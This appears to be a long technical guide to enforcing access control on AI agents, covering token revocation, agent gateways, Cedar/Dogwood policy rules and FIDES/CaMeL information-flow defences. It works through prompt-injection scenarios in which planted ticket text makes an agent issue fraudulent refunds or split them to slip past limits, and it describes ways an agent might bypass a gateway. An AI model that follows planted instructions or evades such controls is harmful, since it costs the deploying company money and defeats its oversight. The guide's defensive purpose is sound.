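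**Continuous access evaluation** (CAE) is Microsoft's alternative. When someone disables an account, for example, Entra notifies participating services, which reject the token before it expires. The software must then request a new token, which Entra can refuse. Microsoft says this process can take up to 15 minutes.

Insinuator tested the system with employees' tokens. SharePoint and Teams usually rejected a token within 10 to 40 seconds of the event, while Exchange Online often took up to five minutes. The testers made only three measurements for each combination of service and event. Coverage was a bigger weakness than speed, since only 33 of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens the testers could inspect, or about 4.5%, supported CAE. Azure Key Vault, where companies store passwords and keys, showed no sign of support.

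Agents that act as themselves probably get less protection than employees do. For software identities, continuous access evaluation covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*. Disabling or deleting the identity triggers it, as does detecting high risk. An administrator can also mark the software as compromised with a single command, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026). Agent identities derive from these software identities, but Microsoft's page doesn't mention them, so the retailer should test whether continuous access evaluation works for its agents.

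The software must also request a token that supports CAE, and an attacker who has stolen the means to get new tokens can request an ordinary one instead. Microsoft offers no public way for other companies' systems to receive the notifications directly, so the retailer's payment system would still accept all 6,000 calls.

Continuous access evaluation (CAE) can lengthen the time an agent keeps access it should have lost. Microsoft relies on events to end access in CAE sessions, so it lets their tokens last up to 28 hours, though only 7 of the 33 services in Insinuator's tests issued tokens that lasted so long. An agent making two calls a second could make 201,600 calls in 28 hours. Removing a role isn't among the documented events, so an agent that loses a permission might be able to keep using it until its token expires.

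### Microsoft's SPIFFE prototype

Microsoft has also built a prototype that rechecks policy on each request. Microsoft's *Identity Research for Agent Management Using SPIFFE Documentation* describes the prototype as a demonstration of agents calling other services. A small program called a sidecar runs beside each service and handles its traffic. The sidecar checks whether policy still allows the agent before passing on a request.

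The sidecar keeps each answer for 30 to 60 seconds so that it doesn't have to ask on every call. An agent making two calls a second could therefore make 60 to 120 more calls after it is blocked.

| How the block takes effect | Delay | Calls at two a second |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing rechecks the token | 50 minutes | 6,000 |
| CAE, Microsoft's outer limit | 15 minutes | 1,800 |
| CAE on Exchange Online, slow case in Insinuator's tests | 5 minutes | 600 |
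| CAE on SharePoint and Teams, most tests | 10–40 seconds | 20–80 |
| SPIFFE prototype, by design | 30–60 seconds | 60–120 |

The prototype's figures describe a design, not a product's measured performance. Its risk scores come from a mock security portal, and its actual Conditional Access policy runs in report-only mode. When agents call each other directly, the receiving application blocks requests only after Entra has issued the token. Microsoft's *ADR-010* (2026), a design record still marked "proposed", estimates that each recheck would add 5 to 20 milliseconds. If the sidecar couldn't reach the policy service, it would refuse all requests, so an outage of that service would stop every agent behind the sidecar.

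The sidecar may recheck a request without reading all of it, because it stores its answers by token, web path and type of request. If the order number and amount are in the request body, the fraudster's six refunds look identical to the sidecar, and it uses one stored answer for all six.

### Which limits Microsoft could remove

Microsoft could remove several of these limits by changing its products. A delegated token already identifies both the user and the agent, so Entra could apply policies for either one. Conditional Access can block ordinary software by location, but it doesn't yet offer that condition for an agent acting as itself. Microsoft could also extend CAE to more of its services and open it to other companies' systems.

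Entra could partly make up for the lack of extra verification. An agent can't enter a code from a phone, but Entra could ask its owner to approve the token. Priya might agree to do that for a rare request to read payroll, but she couldn't do it for tickets that arrive overnight, and frequent requests would cause consent fatigue.

Systems of this kind can't control access through API keys, because an agent using a key doesn't request a token that the identity provider could refuse. The retailer can reduce this problem by removing the keys it doesn't need and securing the rest.

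Deciding when the token is issued has other limits. Entra can't check the amount of a refund that the agent hasn't yet requested, or account for what the agent will read during the next hour. The retailer could narrow the gap by making the agent request a separate token for each refund, with the order and amount in the request. If the agent issues 500 refunds a day, that means 500 token requests instead of 24 hourly ones, which is still a small load. But the identity provider would also need the ticket to check whether the order was the right one. It would then be checking individual tool calls, which a gateway can do without issuing a token each time.

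Revocation is delayed for a similar reason. Tokens are useful because the payment system can accept them without checking with Entra again, but this also means it can keep accepting a token after access has been revoked in Entra. Shorter token lifetimes, notifications and rechecks all reduce the delay by making the payment system depend more on Entra.

### Whether identity should be the main control point

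Companies that sell identity products want identity at the centre of agent security. In a sponsored VentureBeat article, Matt Caulfield of Cisco calls identity "the one layer that reaches all of them", whether an agent runs on a laptop, in a data centre or inside another company's service. He argues that network controls and threat detection also depend on knowing which agent is acting.

Caulfield doesn't think a login and a broad token are enough. He wants what he calls action control, such as permission to merge one code change in one repository during the next five minutes. To enforce that, Cisco has to place its own checks between the agent and the resource.

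Okta, best known for employee logins, has moved the same way, launching an agent gateway in September 2026 (Anthony, 2026, *Agent gateway lets Okta police AI agent runtime actions*). Ric Smith, Okta's president of products and technology, describes this as a major change for a company that had mostly stayed out of the path of its customers' traffic. In 2027 Okta plans to add "intent-based authorization", which would go beyond checking identity by using an agent's context and permitted tools to decide whether an action should proceed. Researchers have not yet worked out how to make those permissions narrow without blocking legitimate work.

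AWS puts more weight on authorization at the tool boundary. Its AgentCore platform can compare each tool call, including the arguments, with written rules before the tool runs. The argument for checking at this point is that the money moves during the call, and the order and amount aren't known until then. In practice, though, every tool has to be behind the check, and a developer can bypass it by connecting a tool directly.

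Kaptein and colleagues argue that even checking each tool call on its own is not enough. They want the policy engine to base its decisions on the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far and its proposed next action. They treat ordinary access control as a special case that ignores the earlier steps. Their approach requires a reliable record of those steps, including ones taken in other systems, and somebody has to work out which combinations of steps are harmful.

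The retailer's agent shows where the positions differ in practice.

| Case | Token issue | Each tool call | Whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, acting as itself, tries to read the ledger | Blocked | Blocked, if the ledger is behind the check | Blocked, on the same condition |
| A ticket asks for six refunds on other orders | Missed | Blocked, if the check knows the ticket's order | Blocked, on the same condition |
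| The agent splits a $240 refund into three of $80 | Missed | Missed, if each call is judged alone | Blocked, if a rule adds up refunds |
| A customer lies about a broken kettle | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Caulfield is right that identity has to come first, because the later checks also need to know which agent is acting, but it isn't the main control for every risk. Rule 1 is well worth the effort for the ledger, because it alone covers all the agents that use their own Entra identities, including ones the retailer hasn't found yet. It does almost nothing for refunds, because the customer-service agent is supposed to have a payment token. The retailer should try rule 1 in report-only mode before turning it on, then put most of its effort into the refund tool, where a hijacked agent could cost it the most money.

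## Routing tool calls through a gateway and writing its rules

An agent gateway can check the order number and amount of each refund, which the identity provider can't see when it issues a token.

### One refund, step by step

Maria's $45 refund passes through the gateway like this:

1. The agent's application sends the gateway the refund request and an access token. The token's audience is now the gateway, because the agent no longer contacts the payment system itself. The gateway checks the token's signature, expiry time and audience.
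2. The gateway looks up the refund tool in the registry, finds its address and compares the arguments with its schema. A request with "forty-five" in the amount field fails here.
3. The policy engine compares the agent, the tool and the arguments with the retailer's rules and allows the refund.
4. The gateway takes the payment system's credential from an encrypted store and attaches it to the request.
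5. It calls the payment system, which refunds $45 and returns a confirmation.
6. It inspects the confirmation and removes anything the agent has no use for, such as a card number.
7. It logs the call and passes the rest of the confirmation to the agent.

If one of the first three steps fails, the agent receives an error and the payment system never sees the request.

If the connection drops after step 5, Maria has her money, but the agent has no confirmation and may request the refund again. *Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a gateway that gives each action a key tied to its task and detects a second request with the same key. The retailer needs a similar check, because the repeated request would pass every other one.

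### Credentials the agent never holds

Step 4 is called credential brokering. Okta's *The AI security blind spot in your enterprise* describes the usual alternative, in which a developer pastes a GitHub token and a Slack token into an agent's configuration file. If an attacker then plants text that gets the agent to reveal that file, the attacker has both tokens.

With brokering, neither the agent's files nor its conversation contains a payment credential. A hijacked agent can still request refunds, but each request has to pass the retailer's rules. A thief with the credential could skip those rules and refund any amount the payment system accepts.

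The agent still needs a credential to identify itself to the gateway, and an attacker can steal that too. *AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an open-source gateway from the security company Tuskira. Each agent sends the gateway a key and the name of a profile that lists its permitted tools. Unless an administrator binds the key to one profile, anyone who holds it can name any profile, including the one with the most access. A short-lived token tied to the agent's private key would be safer than a fixed gateway key.

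Brokering also shortens the delay in cutting off an agent. In the earlier calculation, that delay allowed 6,000 more calls. If the gateway checks a current list of blocked agents on every request, a blocked agent's next call fails, even if the call is to a payment provider that accepts only API keys. Okta advertises this as instant revocation, but it works only for tools that the agent can't reach any other way.

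### Where the check can run

The simplest place for a policy check is inside the agent's own process. Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit works this way. In *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies*, Jinno (2026) tried out an add-on that does the same for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents. Planted text alone can't skip such a check, but a malicious software package in the same process could call the payment function directly or change the check.

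This is the main complaint of Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), whose *AgentKernel* proposes a security layer that works like an operating system for agents. They cite Microsoft's description of its toolkit as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation". They also object that checking a tool's arguments can't control what the tool does next. For example, a tool with permission to resize Maria's photograph might start a second program that reads other customers' files.

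AgentKernel turns each permission into a list of operations that the operating system will allow. It installs the list before the tool starts, using eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small checking programs inside the core of the operating system. The list applies to the tool and every program the tool starts.

But the operating system can't distinguish a $45 refund from a $900 refund, because both are encrypted messages to the same address, so AgentKernel also needs a check that reads the tool call.

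| Where the check runs | Can it tell a $45 refund from a $900 one? | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's process | Yes | Other code in the same process |
| In a companion process beside the agent | Yes, if it reads the whole request | Connections that skip the companion |
| At a network gateway | Yes | Direct connections, local tools and scripts |
| In the operating system | No | Harmful requests over a permitted connection |

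The criticism of in-process toolkits is sound, but it matters most for agents that run code or load packages nobody has reviewed. The retailer's agent does neither, so an in-process check would stop most of what a fraudster's ticket could make it try. The retailer still has reason to prefer a gateway, because checks scattered across many agents and tools are hard to audit, as AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* points out. Without a gateway, the retailer would have to find and update every copy of its refund rule across 150 agents whenever the rule changed.

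AgentKernel also has weaknesses. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that eBPF has limited availability on Windows and macOS, and they have postponed formal proofs of their design. They based their unfavourable ratings of rival products on public documentation and code.

### Testing whether an agent can go around the gateway

Pan and Hou write that bypassing their gateway is "architecturally impossible, not merely discouraged". Zou and colleagues also call their boundary non-bypassable, but only if the agent has no other path to its models, tools and storage. They say that whoever deploys the system must ensure this. AWS claims only that its rules apply to tool traffic routed through its gateway.

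The retailer can find out which description fits its system by trying to bypass the gateway in three ways from the machine where the agent runs.

The first is a direct network connection. A tester takes an old payment key and contacts the payment system without using the gateway. If a refund goes through, agents can bypass the gateway. Cloud platforms may leave this path open. Aviatrix, which sells network security, says agents on Google's managed platform have unrestricted outbound internet access by default. A firewall can limit the agent's server to connections with the gateway and the model provider. The retailer should also have the payment system refuse every caller except the gateway, because that blocks agents on servers the retailer hasn't found.

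The next test covers local tools. An MCP server can run on the same machine as the agent and exchange messages with it directly, so the calls never cross the network. The tester installs a harmless local tool, has the agent call it and looks for the call in the gateway's log. The customer-service agent has no local tools and should have no way to add one. Coding assistants on staff laptops are much more likely to fail this test.

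Gateway rules are hard to apply to code execution because a script can read files and open connections without a separate tool call for each. The gateway receives only one request to run the script, and evaluating that request would require predicting what the script will do. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* presents an open-source way to narrow this gap. Scripts use a language with no built-in access to the computer, and the software checks every operation they request against a policy. This doesn't help if the agent can also run an ordinary Python script.

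The claim that bypassing the gateway is "architecturally impossible" therefore depends on the whole deployment, and one forgotten key can make it false. Even a gateway that nobody can bypass may allow the wrong request. Pan and Hou report a 0.5% rate of "unreviewed risk execution errors" in their own system.

### AWS's refund rule

Cedar is an open-source language that AWS developed for writing access rules. Each request has a principal (who is asking), an action (which tool), a resource (here, the gateway) and a context, which holds the tool's arguments. A rule either permits or forbids the requests it matches.

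AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* starts with two requirements. Only a user named John may process refunds, and refunds must be "$500 or less". Shortened, the rule that follows is:

```text
permit (
  principal is OAuthUser,
  action == Action::"process_refund",
  resource == Gateway::"refund-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.getTag("username") == "John" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits. Suppose John asks for three refunds, and this is the only rule:

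| Amount | Stated requirement | Cedar's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | Allow | Allow | The rule matches |
| $500 | Allow | Deny | 500 is not less than 500, so no rule matches |
| $700 | Deny | Deny | No rule matches |

The rule never mentions $700. Cedar denies that refund by default, just as it would deny a refund from anyone other than John.

The $500 refund shows how easily a rule can differ from the requirement it implements. Replacing `<` with `<=` fixes the rule. Here the mistake only makes an honest customer wait, but the same mistake in another rule could let through a payment that should be stopped. Confusing units causes worse errors. If the refund tool takes amounts in cents, this rule stops every refund of $5 or more. If the tool takes dollars and the limit is written in cents, the limit would be a hundred times too high.

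Number types can also cause errors, though less dangerous ones. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, whole-number and decimal arguments become different types in Cedar. A rule that compares them incorrectly fails validation, so its author learns of the mistake before the rule affects any refunds.

A forbid rule overrides every permit rule, whatever order the rules are in. In AWS's post on Cedar, one rule permits refunds within a $500 limit and another forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order. A $300 refund request for a 120-day-old order matches both rules, so Cedar denies it. An exception in a forbid rule only stops that rule from applying, so another rule must still permit the request.

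This gives the retailer an emergency switch. AWS suggests a forbid rule with no conditions, which blocks every tool call through the gateway, and a narrower one that turns off a single tool. During a fraud, the retailer could stop refunds but let the agent keep answering questions about deliveries.

AWS customers now write their rules in Dogwood, a newer language. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* states that every Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule. Dogwood adds conditions on content and on an agent's earlier actions. The retailer will need conditions on earlier actions to catch three $80 refunds that each pass alone.

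### Facts the model can't change

A rule can use the signed claims in the access token and the tool's arguments. Text planted in a ticket can't alter the claims, but the model writes the arguments, and a model hijacked by that text can write whatever the fraudster wants.

In another AWS example, platinum customers get a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited-edition and seasonal products. The customer's tier comes from the token, but the quantity and product types come from the model. The rule rejects unexpected arguments "deterministically", as AWS says, but it can't reject false ones. If a hijacked model leaves "limited_edition" out of the product list, the exception doesn't apply and the discount goes through.

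The 90-day rule has the same weakness, because the model also fills in the order date as an argument. It could enter yesterday's date for a kettle bought two years ago. The refund tool should look up the order date itself and ignore the one the model entered.

The retailer's most important rule ties each refund to the order in the ticket. If the model supplies both order numbers, the fraudster's text can make it write the same number twice. One of them has to come from a source the model can't touch. The retailer could have its ticket system supply the order number and its identity provider put that number into a separate token for each ticket:

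```text
permit (
  principal is OAuthUser,
  action == Action::"process_refund",
  resource == Gateway::"support-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("ticket_order") &&
  principal.getTag("ticket_order") == context.input.order &&
  context.input.amount <= 100
};
```

Maria's ticket concerns order 5182. When the agent requests a $45 refund for that order, the order number matches the one in the token, so Cedar allows the refund. When the fraudster's ticket makes the agent request refunds on six other orders, none of the order numbers match the token, so Cedar denies all six.

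The rule doesn't check that the kettle cost $45, so a $99 refund on Maria's order would also pass. The payment system should cap each refund at the price paid. The retailer also has to choose a gateway setup that exposes the claims. On AWS, rules can use the claims when agents sign in with OAuth tokens, but only the caller's identifier when agents sign in through AWS's own access system.

### Hiding tools the agent may not use

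When an agent asks AWS's gateway for its list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that the current rules would always deny. It finds these by partial evaluation, which means working through the rules with the facts already known, such as the caller and the tool, and leaving the tool's arguments open. For example, it leaves out a tool that deletes customer accounts if no rule permits it, but keeps a refund tool if the rules would allow some refunds.

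Gateways have to check each call even when they hide tools from the agent, because a fraudster who knows or guesses a hidden tool's name can put it in his ticket. AWS's argument that a model can't try to use a tool it doesn't know exists is therefore too strong, though its gateway also evaluates every call. According to Pogorelec, Tuskira's gateway checks each call too, and refuses an agent that someone has persuaded to call a tool it was never shown. Hiding tools still prevents wasted attempts and keeps unneeded descriptions out of the model's input.

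### What automated analysis can prove

AWS can check rules written in Cedar against all possible requests, whereas a tester who tries 200 refund requests learns only how the rules treat those 200. Cedar has no loops and keeps no memory between requests, so AWS can translate a set of rules into logical formulas. A solver then either finds a request that gives a particular result or proves that none exists.

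This finds rules that don't work. In one AWS example, a refund rule requires the customer's tier to be both gold and platinum. No request can satisfy it, because the author wrote "and" instead of "or". Another rule covers orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, so it permits everything.

Conflicts between rules are harder to spot by eye. AWS gives this pair:

- Permit refunds below $100 for gold customers.
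- Forbid refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers.

A gold customer's $50 refund matches both rules, so Cedar denies it. Any refund below $100 is also below $500, so the first rule can never allow a refund. The solver can prove this, but it can't determine which rule is wrong. Whoever wrote the second rule may have meant to forbid refunds above $500.

The analysis can also compare a rule before and after an edit. Suppose a shop permits bulk discounts on orders of 50 items or more, except for limited-edition products. An edit then limits the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The new rule permits more discounts, because limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 items now qualify, although the added condition makes it look stricter.

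| Limited-edition order | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 40 units | Deny | Deny |
| 73 units | Deny | Allow |
| 250 units | Deny | Deny |

AWS's tool labels the new rule "more permissive", which is correct for orders of 50 to 200 units. Someone at the shop still has to decide whether to discount those orders.

The post says organisations need "mathematical certainty that their policies will behave as intended". The solver can prove how a policy behaves, but it can't check whether that behaviour is what the organisation intended. AWS's own $500 rule permits some requests, denies others and conflicts with nothing, so it would pass every check described here whether or not it did what its author intended.

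Having a model write the rules doesn't remove the problem. In AWS's feature for translating plain English into Cedar, a language model drafts the rule, a validator confirms that the tools and arguments exist, and the solver looks for rules that allow or deny everything. AWS warns users that "precision is essential for security". A manager who types "up to $500" should therefore write down the expected answers for $499, $500 and $501 before looking at the code, and then run those three requests.

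AWS extended this approach on December 1, 2026, by previewing Greenlight, a service that turns a company's plain-language rules into enforced ones and uses automated reasoning to verify that agents stay within them. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that companies will have to test each rule only once. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) adds that the service looks for gaps and for risky combinations of access.

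The analyst Frank Dickson sets out the proofs' assumptions in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026). The proofs assume that tools accurately report what they did, so they don't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another. The permission check also doesn't confirm that the agent can't reach a different gateway. Dickson praises AWS for documenting these limits. In his view, mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is the right one. Greenlight may save the retailer a lot of testing, but the retailer still has to run the three bypass tests and check its refund limit by hand.

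### Trying rules before enforcing them

A mistaken rule can block legitimate customers within seconds of taking effect, so AWS and Google offer a trial mode like Entra's report-only mode.

AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two settings with the same name. The first tests a single rule while the rest stay in force. The second applies to the whole policy engine, so no rule blocks anything, even if the rule itself is set to "active". An administrator who confuses the two could turn off the retailer's refund limit without noticing. Google's dry-run setting for access rules also lets all traffic through, so the payment system should keep its own limit during the trial.

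For each rule on trial, AWS counts the requests whose outcome the rule would have changed. Suppose the retailer tests the 90-day rule for two weeks and finds 40 refunds that the rule would have blocked. Priya's team reads them and finds that 31 were for products with a two-year guarantee. The team adds an exception and repeats the trial until the log contains only refunds it wants to refuse. Then it enforces the rule. If complaints follow, AWS lets the team return the rule to trial mode without deleting it.

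AWS treats a sustained count of zero would-be blocks as the sign that a rule won't block current traffic. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of requests. At 500 refunds a day, a two-week trial covers 7,000. If the rule would have blocked none of them, the true rate could still be as high as 3 / 7,000, or about 0.04%, at 95% confidence, which is roughly one wrongly refused refund every five days. A trial in October also contains few of the unusual returns that follow Christmas.

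The log can also be empty because the rule never matches, for example if its author misspelled a product type. The retailer should therefore send requests that the rule ought to stop, such as the fraudster's six refunds in a test ticket, and confirm that they appear in the log.

AWS compares each trial rule with the active rules but not with other trial rules, which can make the counts misleading. Suppose the retailer tests a rule permitting refunds as store credit alongside the 90-day rule. For a store-credit refund on an old order, the log shows that the new permit would have allowed it. The 90-day rule shows no effect, because the active rules already refuse store credit. Once both rules are live, Cedar refuses the refund under the 90-day rule. Trying rules that affect the same tool one after another is safer.

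### How AWS, Google and Okta differ

AWS made its policy feature generally available on March 3, 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Google Cloud describes its product in *Set up Agent Gateway*. Okta's post presents its gateway as a research release that companies apply to test.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Okta |
|---|---|---|---|
| What access rules test | The caller's claims, the tool and its arguments | The agent's identity and its destination, with finer control over registered tools | The agent, the user and the tool |
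| Credentials for tools | The gateway signs in to tools, for example with its own AWS role | A separate manager, announced in preview, handles tokens for agents acting for users | The gateway holds them |
| Trial mode | For one rule or for all | For access rules and plain-language rules | None mentioned in the post |
| Agents covered | Those that send tool calls through the gateway | Those on two Google platforms, with other Kubernetes clusters in limited preview | Any that staff can point at Okta's address |

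AWS has the clearest advantage for the refund limit because its rules can compare the amount and the order with exact values. Google offers optional plain-language rules about how agents use tools and also lets companies connect their own authorization software. In *Introducing Agent Gateway ISV ecosystem for security and governance*, Verma and Katkade (2026) explain that Google's policy engine can leave access decisions to Okta, so a company may use both.

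Okta's gateway is most useful for agents that the company using it didn't build. Okta says these agents need no code changes, only a new address for their tools. But an employee can keep the old access by leaving the old address in place, unless the retailer removes the credentials from the laptop. Okta contrasts its product with traditional gateways, which it says rely on fixed keys and can't attribute a call to a user. That comparison is unfair to its current rivals, since AWS's rules can use the user's claims and Tuskira's free gateway also keeps credentials away from agents.

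The retailer would choose a gateway mostly by where its agents run. Google's gateway must be in the same region as the agents it governs, so a company with agents in Europe and the United States needs at least two gateways, each with its own registry and rules, and has to keep them consistent.

### Delay, outages and concentrated risk

The policy check itself adds very little delay. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* says application developers typically report less than a millisecond per decision. At that rate, checking Maria's four tool calls takes under 4 milliseconds, though the extra trip across the network may take longer. By comparison, Pan and Hou's system takes a median of 8.4 seconds for its simplest class of task.

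Asking a second language model to review each action is much slower. Pan and Hou reserved that review for riskier tasks, which cut latency by 46.8% and the cost of running the models by 58.2% compared with applying every check to every task. An exact rule for the refund limit costs almost nothing to run, so it makes sense to use the second model only for checks that can't be written as rules.

Outages are a more serious problem. Google's sample configuration allows one second for the access check to respond and refuses the request if it doesn't. At 2,000 tickets a day, an hour-long outage leaves about 83 tickets waiting, and some customers will have a refund but no email about it. The opposite setting lets requests through unchecked, so an attacker could bypass the refund rules by overloading the policy service. The retailer should block refunds during an outage but might let the agent keep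 reading the public returns policy.

A gateway also concentrates risk. Anyone who steals its stored credentials could get into the payment, email and account systems. The Drift theft showed the danger of one company holding tokens for many systems. Anyone who can edit the rules can raise every agent's limits at once, and a careless forbid rule can stop every agent. Attackers may also target stored traffic. By default, Tuskira's demonstration setup keeps the text of model requests and responses, which may include customers' messages.

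The retailer can limit the damage by keeping the payment credential in a separate store and requiring a second person to approve changes to refund rules. It should also enforce the $100 limit in the payment system, so that a thief who takes over the gateway still could not issue a $900 refund. Someone will have to keep the two limits consistent.

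## Writing rules that take an agent's earlier actions into account

A gateway that judges each call separately can't catch steps that are harmful only in combination. At a shop with a $500 refund limit, it would allow two $300 refunds on the same $600 espresso machine. It would also let an agent read the customer database and then email customers' addresses to a supplier, if the company permits each action on its own.

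The refunds are easier to handle, because the gateway only has to add them up. The email is harder, since most emails that follow a database lookup are harmless.

### Adding up refunds

The shop can apply its limit to the total instead of to each request:

```text
Permit a refund if
  (refunds already made on this order) + (this refund) <= $500
```

After the first $300, the second request would bring the total to $600, so the gateway refuses it.

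The shop should store this total with the order, not with the agent's task. Otherwise the customer could open a second ticket about the same machine, and the total would start again at zero. Even then, if two agents handle the two tickets at the same moment, both may find a total of $0 and both refunds may go through. The payment system can prevent this by checking the total and recording the new refund in a single operation.

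Kaptein and colleagues expect most rules about earlier steps to need only a few stored facts for each task, such as the number of steps so far, the most sensitive data the agent has read and whether a person has approved anything. The policy engine updates these facts after each step, so it doesn't have to reread the whole path.

Some rules also depend on facts about other agents. Suppose a bank must keep its advisers' knowledge of pending deals away from its traders. An adviser's agent reads a deal file and then passes a task to a trading agent. Neither agent's own record shows a violation, so the engine can refuse the handover only if it keeps a record that covers both agents.

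### Scoring an agent's path

Kaptein and colleagues propose a general form for these rules. Each policy takes four inputs: the agent and its registry details, the steps it has taken, the action it proposes and the shared record. It returns a score from 0 to 1, which they interpret as the probability that the action would violate the policy. The same inputs must always give the same score, so that an auditor can reproduce a decision later.

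If p₁ to pₙ are the scores from n policies, the engine combines them as

v = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

Suppose an agent wants to send an email outside the company at step 20 of a task. The company grades the sensitivity of data from 0 to 4, and the agent has read grade 3 data. One policy divides these numbers and returns 3/4 = 0.75. Another policy limits tasks to 50 steps and returns 20/50 = 0.40. The combined score is

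v = 1 − 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.85.

The engine compares this score with thresholds the company has set. It then allows the email, pauses the task (for example, to ask a person) or ends the task.

The formula gives the chance of at least one violation only if the scores are real probabilities and the violations are independent. The 0.40 is not a probability, because an agent at step 20 of 50 hasn't broken the step limit. Even if both scores were accurate probabilities, the chance of at least one violation could be anywhere from 0.75 to 1, depending on how often the two happened together. It would be 0.75 if the less likely violation happened only alongside the other, and 1 if they overlapped as little as possible.

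The problem gets worse as a company adds policies. Ten policies that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. If all ten respond to the same fact, such as an unfamiliar recipient, the real probability may still be 0.05. A company that blocks everything above 0.30 would refuse the action even though each policy returned only 0.05. Kaptein and colleagues list this as an open problem, although they also write that the score "does not grow artificially" with the number of policies.

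Their method for managing many agents at once has another gap. The company sets a risk budget, and the score of each task's last step counts towards it. But the data policy returns 0 for any action that sends nothing outside the company. If an agent emails a stranger and then writes a closing note, the data policy adds nothing to the task's final score.

Kaptein and Khan's paper has no experiments, so it can't show how much these problems matter in practice. Both work for Kyvvu, which is developing a policy engine of this kind. The engine treats the scores as indicators of severity, because calibrating them as probabilities would require a large set of real runs in which people had marked the violations.

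The retailer can avoid most of these difficulties by using only yes-or-no rules, which Kaptein and colleagues expect to make up the large majority of rules. If every score is 0 or 1, the formula blocks any action that breaks a rule, and independence no longer matters.

### Labelling data by origin and permitted readers

A yes-or-no rule against emailing outsiders after reading customer data would stop the leak to the supplier, but it would also stop nearly every reply from the retailer's agent, which looks up an account before it answers. The data policy has the same weakness, because it scores Maria's delivery date the same whether the email goes to her or to a stranger. A better rule would depend on whose data the email contains.

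Information-flow tracking makes such rules possible by attaching labels to data and carrying them along as the agent works. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system with two kinds of label. One shows whether the data is trusted or an outsider could have tampered with it, and the other lists who may read it.

When the agent combines data, the stricter label applies. Suppose Maria and the support team may read Maria's account, while Daniel and the support team may read Daniel's. A draft based on both accounts has only the support team on its list:

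{Maria, support} ∩ {Daniel, support} = {support}.

FIDES can then apply two rules before each tool call:

- An agent may take a consequential action, such as a refund, only if no untrusted data influenced the request.
- An agent may send data only to people on its list of readers.

The second rule would stop the agent from emailing that draft to Maria. It limits what a hijacked agent can leak, but it doesn't prevent prompt injection.

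Applying the labels strictly would soon stop the agent from working. FIDES can't trace which parts of a conversation influenced a model's output, so by default it gives the output the combined label of everything the model read. Once the agent has read Maria's ticket, every later request is untrusted, so the agent can't refund her kettle.

### Keeping customers' text out of the plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, gets around this problem by using two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain that one model writes a program for the whole task before it has seen any outside data. A second model reads the outside data but can't call tools. For Maria's ticket, the program might look like this:

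```python
ticket = read_ticket(7731)
damaged = ask_second_model("Did the item arrive damaged?", ticket.text)
if damaged == "yes":
    refund(order=ticket.order, amount=ticket.price_paid)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), it records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks the company's policies before every tool call.

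The fraudster's ticket can make the second model answer "yes", but it can't add six refunds, because the program contains only one and takes the order number from the ticket system. Planted text can't add branches to the program, though it can affect which one runs.

FIDES also has a planning model and a second model without tools, but it plans one step at a time. It hides untrusted text from the planning model, which can query the second model about it. The planning model can also read the text directly, but its later requests then become untrusted. This makes FIDES more flexible than CaMeL, which can't change its plan in response to the data. Costa and colleagues also designed a way to restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, so that a company could safely let it trigger an action, but they left this feature out of their tests.

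Both designs assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. But in a support chat, the user may be the fraudster. If the retailer's application passes his messages to the planning model as instructions, the model may write all six refunds into the program. The application should instead give the model a fixed instruction, such as "handle ticket 7731", and supply the customer's words only as data.

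The labels also have to be right. If someone marks delivery notes as trusted because they come from the retailer's own database, a fraudster can plant instructions in the notes.

Even with correct labels, some harm remains possible. FIDES controls where data goes, but not what someone can infer from the agent's actions. If the agent books a courier only for refunds above $100, the courier can tell that the refund is above $100 without seeing the order. Planted text can also make the second model write a false or empty summary. Neither system prevents ordinary mistakes, such as misreading what Maria wants.

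*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that features of Python make the programs CaMeL's interpreter runs hard to analyse in advance, and recommends a simpler language designed for security. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, to check plans before they run.

### How many tasks the checks prevent

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES let 21 through without its policy checks and none with them.

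The zero result depends on labels that a company might not be able to reproduce. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the test used it, so they knew in advance which fields to distrust. The retailer would have to work out for itself which fields attackers could use.

The checks also stopped the agent from completing many legitimate tasks. These are the completion rates with no attack:

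| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

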